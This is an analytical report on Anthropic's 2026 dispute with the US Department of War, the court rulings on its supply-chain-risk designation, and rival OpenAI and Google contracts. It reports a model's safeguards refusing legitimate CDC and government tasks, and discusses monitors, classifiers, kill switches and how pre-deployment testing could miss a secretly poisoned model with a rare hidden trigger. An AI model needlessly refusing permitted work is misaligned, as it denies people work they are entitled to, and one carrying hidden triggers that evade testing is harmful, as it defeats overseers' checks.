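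Some countermeasures affect honest customers without banning them. To protect Claude's reasoning, Anthropic stops new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1, which a developer might want to do for ordinary reasons. The US agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A customer wrongly suspected of copying could keep paying for worse answers without knowing it, whereas a suspended customer knows that something is wrong and can complain.

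## Anthropic and the Department of War: what the company could see and stop

Anthropic could not see how the US military used Claude because the military ran it on systems that Anthropic could not reach. It could watch Chinese companies copy Claude because their requests passed through Anthropic's systems. Much of the public evidence about what Anthropic could do comes from its lawsuit over the supply chain risk designation, especially the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

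### How the military came to use Claude

The military began using Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security agencies and supplied through other companies' platforms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

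Anthropic's use policy for the Department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

For a long time the Department showed no sign of objecting to the two prohibitions. While both were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The government's file records no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the public dispute.

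### From negotiations to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for its staff. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

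A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Amodei because some of the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent was legal. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and can do this for a whole population. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Department to make the technology more reliable, but the Department did not take up the offer.

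The Department objected on practical grounds as well as on principle. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that the two categories had a considerable grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The point about grey areas is fair. If a system picks targets and an officer approves each one within two seconds, people could argue for months about whether it is fully autonomous.

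On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He said the two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it. He also promised to help the Department move to another supplier.

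President Trump announced the government's response on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline. He told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that depended on it, such as the Department of War, six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that period, he wrote, it would face "major civil and criminal consequences". About an hour later Hegseth directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI announced its own deal for the military's classified networks within hours, Scientific American reported.

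Michael then set out the risk in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But on the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Two days before that email, he had described Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. It is hard to believe that he was about to sign a contract with a company he thought might sabotage a military operation.

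### What Anthropic could see and control

The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor, which scored prompts for risk but could not affect the model's behaviour. The court found that Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores.

Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model to the Department or one of its main contractors. After that, the model was fixed and did not learn or degrade with use.

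Any change to the model required replacing it completely. The Department and outside cloud companies tested each new model before the Department approved it. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, though it responded to requests and feedback.

The court called the Department's use policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Suppose a military analyst had used Claude Gov to build profiles of 10,000 Americans. The monitor might have given the prompts high risk scores, but it could not have stopped the answers, and Anthropic would not have known about them. Only the model's training could have led it to refuse.

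These findings rest largely on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working". Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reports that Anthropic repeated in an April filing that it had no visibility into deployed models and no kill switch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Department controlled the systems and had a strong motive to look for evidence against the company. The Department said it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never told the court that it had found any.

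### The refusals at the disease control agency

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Refusals were always likely there, because the CDC has everyday reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens and providers of commercial models are especially careful with that subject.

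Anthropic, the government and partner companies resolved the problem together. The court found no evidence that the agency thought Anthropic had limited the model maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was dissatisfied with the solution. The episode is weak evidence of sabotage, but much better evidence that a safeguard designed for the general public can obstruct a legitimate agency before the supplier knows about it.

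The CDC's problem also shows a disadvantage of the military arrangement. Anthropic could respond once it heard about the refusals, but it could not have corrected a model already delivered to a classified network. The Department would have needed a new version, a way around the refusal, or a different supplier. The Department's tests before deployment should have caught many such problems, because the testers used the kinds of prompts that its staff would later send.

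### Michael's case and Anthropic's answers

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company believed the military had crossed its "redlines". His memorandum also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In a declaration of 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

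Ramasamy's declaration followed on 20 March. Four days later Michael filed another declaration, which no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was telling the court that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The government had dropped the memorandum's central claim less than a month after someone with technical knowledge first answered it. Nobody had raised the claim with Anthropic before the designation, when the company could easily have corrected it.

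The government still argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model before delivering it. This is possible in principle, because nobody can tell everything a model will do by reading its weights, and testers can try only a small share of the prompts it will receive. But any AI supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Department also decided when to install a new version, so it could protect itself by keeping the old one. It gave the court no evidence that its tests would miss a harmful change.

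Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said publicly it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", and that Amodei replied that the prohibitions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its use policy.

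If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, Anthropic was offering to relax its rules. A commander may still have good reason to dislike the offer, since honouring the contract would have meant waiting for a private company to answer the telephone. But the technology would not have enforced the wait. Anthropic could not have switched off either the model or a trained refusal over the telephone, so Claude would have responded the same way before and after the call.

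Michael's last complaint was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although the contract clearly allowed that use. He was referring to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the military with operational software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the work, doubted that the operation was legal, or meant something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the government took any measures, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

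Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so it could learn about forbidden uses only from people, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200's recordings. The complaint about the executive's remark is therefore worrying for other suppliers. If officials treat a question to a contractor as a sign of hostility, suppliers have a reason to stop asking and may never learn whether a customer is following its contract.

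### How quickly agencies removed Claude

The government could stop using Claude whenever it liked, and many agencies did so within days. The court recorded some of their actions:

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, a platform it offers to other agencies |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
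| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise a Claude model |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced the end of all use; the models were gone by the end of that week |
| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access to Claude |
| 5 March | Department of War | Ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

None of these agencies had to show that Anthropic had broken a contract. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company has never challenged the Department's right to choose its contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation and the wider ban. The California court temporarily blocked those measures on 26 March and found them unlawful in August, but it never required the Department to use Claude. In September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a separate case, according to Defense News' *US appeals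 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The ban also affected customers outside the government. One partner, which had a contract with Anthropic worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The Jerusalem Post reported that Microsoft had decided it could keep offering Anthropic's products to customers other than the Department of War.

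Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Department, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. These are the company's own forecasts, and the court blocked the measures before anyone could test the forecasts, but they suggest that a government can do a supplier much more financial harm than cancelling its contract would.

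### The slower removal from military systems

Removing Claude was harder for the Department of War than for the Treasury. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Palantir had built prompts and workflows in Maven with Claude, and had to adapt its software to other models.

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and had finished with Maven "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him admitting that relying on a single model had been a mistake. In early October, about a month after the 180 days had run out, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas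 de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster than both. He had a reason to present the change as an improvement. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed this to restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build AI agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

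Claude's final removal came seven months after the ban, which gives Michael's original fear some weight. If a supplier could have shut down Claude in March, the Department would have had no quick replacement inside Maven. It would have been sensible to ask Anthropic whether a shutdown was possible and to start using a second model, whatever the answer. The Department could have done both without the designation, and Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

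### Claude in the Iran war

Soon after the ban, the US military used Claude in operations against Iran, according to a CBS News report relayed on 5 March in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). According to Capital Brief, sources told The Washington Post that Claude was embedded in Maven, which was analysing classified data to find targets and rank them in real time. This did not break the president's order, because the six-month transition allowed the Department to keep using Claude.

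The reports come from anonymous sources, but they fit the court's account of where the military ran Claude. They do not establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike, because Maven combines many kinds of software and data. They also do not show that the military broke Anthropic's policy, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but not all help with targeting. Whether the military complied depended largely on how thoroughly people checked the targets that Maven suggested, and Anthropic had no technical means of finding that out.

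Anthropic did not try to use its one remaining technical power, withholding new models. In *A statement from Dario Amodei* on 5 March, Amodei said the company's priority was to avoid depriving soldiers of important tools during major combat operations. He offered the Department its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition required. Trump had threatened to punish any failure to cooperate, so the offer was not entirely voluntary. But on 26 February, before that threat, Amodei had promised a smooth handover, and he had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help remove Claude.

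### The government's interest in Mythos

While the Department was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking access to Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and provided national security customers with substantial free help. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together.

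The court cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun deploying it. Axios reported that agency heads were rushing to work out how to protect their systems from attackers who might use Mythos. Such an agency has a strong reason to want the model for its own defence, even if it dislikes the supplier.

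The government did not explain to the court why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. It may have had no single view. In early September, the administration still did not fully agree on how to treat Anthropic, and a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

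## Two court rulings on whether a supplier's restrictions are a security risk

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes at once. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under the newer statute. Both courts had to decide whether a supplier's limits on the use of its product can count as a threat to national security. A federal judge in California struck down the designation under the older statute on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the newer statute on 25 September.

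### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is similar but differs in several words.

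| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding forces | Covered information technology products |
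| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |
| Warning to the supplier | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require one | Before the exclusion, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |

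Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### The California ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin reviewed the section 3252 designation together with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban.

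Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his memorandum, Michael treated the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The government argued that its assessment would have been the same if Anthropic had refused the government's terms without public comment. Lin did not accept this, because the two disputed prohibitions had been in force for years and no one in the Department had called them a security risk. When she asked whether the government could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

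She also found a breach of due process, the constitutional right to a fair hearing before the government takes away certain legal rights. The government had barred Anthropic from competing for federal work and officially labeled it an adversary without giving it a chance to correct Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models. The Department could not show that it needed to act urgently, because it decided when to install new model versions.

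Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" in the statute as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. If officials could designate any supplier they found too stubborn or arrogant to trust, she reasoned, the statute would hardly limit them. She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Its letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, not from the under secretary for intelligence as the regulations require. She found the designation arbitrary and its stated reasons apparently a pretext. Michael had produced the supporting memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

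Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside, and she refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. The Department could still choose any AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

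### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The outcome depended largely on the meaning of two verbs. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the technology lobby group CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which implies a bad motive.

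With those meanings, the argument is that Anthropic controls Claude's design by training it, and the training makes Claude decline some tasks. This creates the risk that section 4713 describes, which is that a person will control the design of a product so as to deny some of its functions. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

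Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch for a model running on military systems. The majority accepted this but thought the risk remained, because Anthropic shapes each new version before handing it over and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that must keep replacing its model depends on the supplier's choices, even if the supplier has no control over the copy already running.

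The majority cited as evidence that Claude had more than once refused government users' tasks. It also relied on the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding.

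This evidence is weaker than it seems. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model, and the two prohibitions that caused the dispute were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Anthropic could have trained a later version to refuse such tasks, so the majority described a real possibility, but neither court's account shows that Anthropic planned to.

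The majority also accepted that no measure short of exclusion would be enough. In its view, Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every way each contractor might use Claude. Lin had faulted the Department for not discussing any alternatives.

The two rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that section's definition is narrower than section 4713's. In practice, the government can choose between the two statutes, and section 4713 is now much easier to use against an American supplier.

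### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had said at the oral argument in May, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Her dissent dealt only with the statute. Congress listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and a general word at the end of such a list normally takes its meaning from the specific ones before it. She therefore read "manipulate" to mean deliberate and deceptive tampering with a product. The legislative history supported this reading, she argued, because Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors". She concluded that the act did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

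Henderson then argued that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a limit in its contract would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever the Department considered the limit unreasonable. She added that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

She did not discuss whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that she did not need to, because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

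### Whether the definition covers every supplier

Taken literally, the majority's definition covers any company whose model refuses requests. That includes all the major AI developers, because training a model to refuse means controlling a product's design to deny a function. The definition would also cover a lock that keeps a 51st user out of software licensed for 50, which UCITA allowed without notice.

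The majority's reading also makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant. If a supplier adds an unwanted function to a product without malice, it has not "maliciously introduced" anything, but it has skilfully arranged the product's design, so the word "manipulate" still covers it. Congress would have had little reason to require malice in one phrase and drop the requirement a few words later.

I think Henderson's reading fits the wording better, given what a reader would normally understand by manipulation in a list that begins with sabotage. But the wording of the 2018 law also gives some support to the other side. Congress wrote "any person" where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests that it wanted a broader law. It also added "extract data", which a supplier can do for innocent reasons.

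The only remaining limits are the act's other conditions, which require an official to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But the majority let Hegseth meet the second condition without examining particular uses, so whether a supplier is excluded depends mostly on what the Department wants.

### Testing, and the argument from wartime dependence

Lin thought the Department's own tests of each new version were a good answer to the fear of hidden changes. But tests are less likely to catch rare problems. Suppose a new version refuses one in 200 military requests of a certain type. Testers who try 1,000 typical requests of that type have a 99% chance of seeing at least one refusal. If the model refuses only one in 100,000, because the trigger is an unusual combination of circumstances, they have about a 1% chance of seeing a refusal. Whichever developer made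 the model, testing is therefore likely to catch a broad new restriction but can easily miss a rare refusal or a carefully hidden trigger.

Testing also does not solve the problem of a refusal that the supplier discloses. If Anthropic delivered a version that openly declined to help with certain operations, the Department would have to accept the restriction, keep an ageing model or change supplier. This is the government's strongest argument, because an army that has built a model into its targeting software cannot replace it in a week or settle a contract dispute during a battle. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" vendor reserves control over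 lawful military uses.

In April, the same three appeals judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing the war as the deciding factor. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict.

Dependence is a good reason to find a second supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed the Department to do, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic urgently. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and kept using it during operations against Iran, which is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent for advance notice. The government replied that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin pointed to rules that bar most subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has debarred. But those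 rules exempt off-the-shelf products, which might include the commercial version of Claude, so the government's point has some merit.

### Why the courts disagreed about speech and notice

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether that advocacy prompted the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Department had still awarded it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Department acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Lin considered many of the same events and noted that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

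Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract, so the timing does not show which of the two prompted the government's actions. The legal tests probably mattered more. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted anyway. The D.C. Circuit instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin was also judging a wider set of measures, including a ban on contractors buying Claude for purely civilian work, which looks much more like punishment than removing Claude from military systems does.

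The D.C. Circuit held that any error in the notice given to Anthropic was harmless. The Department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth considered the company's response before refusing on 3 June to change his decision. Because Anthropic lost that challenge, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This reasoning gives officials little incentive to hold the hearing first. Hegseth had announced in February, "This decision is final", and a person who has said so in public is less likely to change course than one who is still deciding.

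The same court had been stricter five weeks earlier in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. In that case, the court said it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. Lin had relied on the Hesai case.

### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its four arguments:

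- The majority's reading of the statute gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the required notice by claiming urgency in a single sentence, and the majority wrongly treated this as harmless.
- The ruling gives an American company "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations" receive under the court's own precedents.
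- The majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in the Department's own words.

The procedural argument looks hardest to answer, given the Hesai decision. The statutory argument matters most to other suppliers, because the Department could give better notice and still exclude them for the same reason.

Before the ruling, fifteen outside briefs had supported Anthropic, from groups including former military chiefs, civil liberties organisations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges. After the petition, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Panetta and the former officials have some authority on what the military needs from its suppliers, but not on how to interpret the wording of a statute.

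*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when the words of Congress pointed to other threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for that forecast, and the petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

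The California case may also continue. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

### What the rulings mean for monitoring and blocking

Under Lin's reading of section 3252, a provider can offer the government a model with a classifier that blocks certain requests, as long as it discloses the classifier. The Department may decline to buy the model, but cannot call the provider an adversary for offering it. A provider that hid the classifier would be in a much weaker position, because concealment is close to what the statute was written to prevent. American courts made a similar distinction in the disputes over disabled software, where suppliers fared better if the contract disclosed their power to disable the software.

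Openness does not give a supplier this protection under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713. A classifier that blocks an answer denies a function. The definition also includes acts that "surveil" a product's use or "extract data". If no bad motive is required, those words could cover a provider that stores a military customer's prompts and checks them for abuse. The monitor in the military version of Claude would be easier to defend, because Anthropic could not read its scores.

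The Department's agreement to such controls would help a provider only while the agreement lasted. A customer that has accepted a classifier has little reason to call it a security risk, but officials and policies change. The Department accepted Anthropic's two prohibitions in 2025, and a year later the D.C. Circuit allowed the Department to exclude Anthropic after the company refused to drop them.

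The effects also reach companies that only use a restricted model. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* says the Justice Department told Lin that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude in their other work, or even as a tool for writing software for a national security system. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that, after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that depends on military work may drop a supplier to avoid arguing about which uses the exclusion covers, so the supplier can lose civilian business that the government had no power to forbid.

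## What OpenAI and Google agreed with the Pentagon

While Anthropic was being pushed out, OpenAI announced a deal with the Department of War for classified networks on 27 February 2026, and Google reportedly followed in April. The Pentagon's AI office had already given both companies awards of up to $200 million each, in the same round as Anthropic and xAI (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI and Google both accepted the "all lawful" use that Anthropic refused. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards, while Google reportedly promised to adjust its own whenever the government asks.

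### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. To protect them, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. It will not install the models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those aboard a drone. OpenAI also runs its safety stack, which includes technical, policy and human controls, according to Fortune (2026).

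OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers in this system and so "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop", a phrase that OpenAI does not explain. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Department breaks it, but does not expect to need to.

OpenAI said it signed because it believes the US military needs strong AI models and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Department and the AI companies. It asked the Department to offer every company the same terms. OpenAI also argued that its safeguards were better than those of earlier suppliers, which had relied mainly on use policies. That fairly describes the military version of Claude, but Anthropic's two prohibitions applied even to legal uses, while OpenAI's published terms follow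 the law much more closely.

### The wording of February and March

The contract lets the Department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The clause does not prohibit this for weapons that no such rule covers.

OpenAI says the Department cannot escape the limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published wording clearly supports this only for one directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", which a court might well take to mean the law in force when the system is used. The unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

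The February wording on surveillance banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention records the government buys from data brokers. Amodei had objected to this kind of legal surveillance. OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, told a critic that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

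After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. The first bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" that uses personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI and the Department had agreed on the language but not signed it.

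The new clauses are an improvement because they cover surveillance that the law may allow. But an agency studying a foreign suspect's contacts might also collect the messages of thousands of Americans. The government calls this "incidental" collection and considers it legal, so it could argue that the surveillance of Americans was not deliberate. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count an AI-written dossier on a citizen as "surveillance" if the facts came from existing databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

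OpenAI also announced that the Department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the two published clauses contains this promise. Carson did not believe it was in the contract, because such a promise would keep OpenAI's models out of much of the intelligence work on the war with Iran.

### The contract papers released in September

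With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the OpenAI amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The section could describe OpenAI's monitoring of the military, the military's supervision of OpenAI, or something else. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the two companies may still have oversight rights in their contracts for classified networks, which the government had not yet released.

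The same amendment allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. These engineers might learn more than a classifier could about how a model is used, since they can talk to the people responsible. But their job is to help those people, much like the Microsoft staff in Tel Aviv who worked with Unit 8200. They would also be few compared with the Department's 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees.

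The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a version of the contract numbered P00003 describes "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security, that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the final contract did not contain it.

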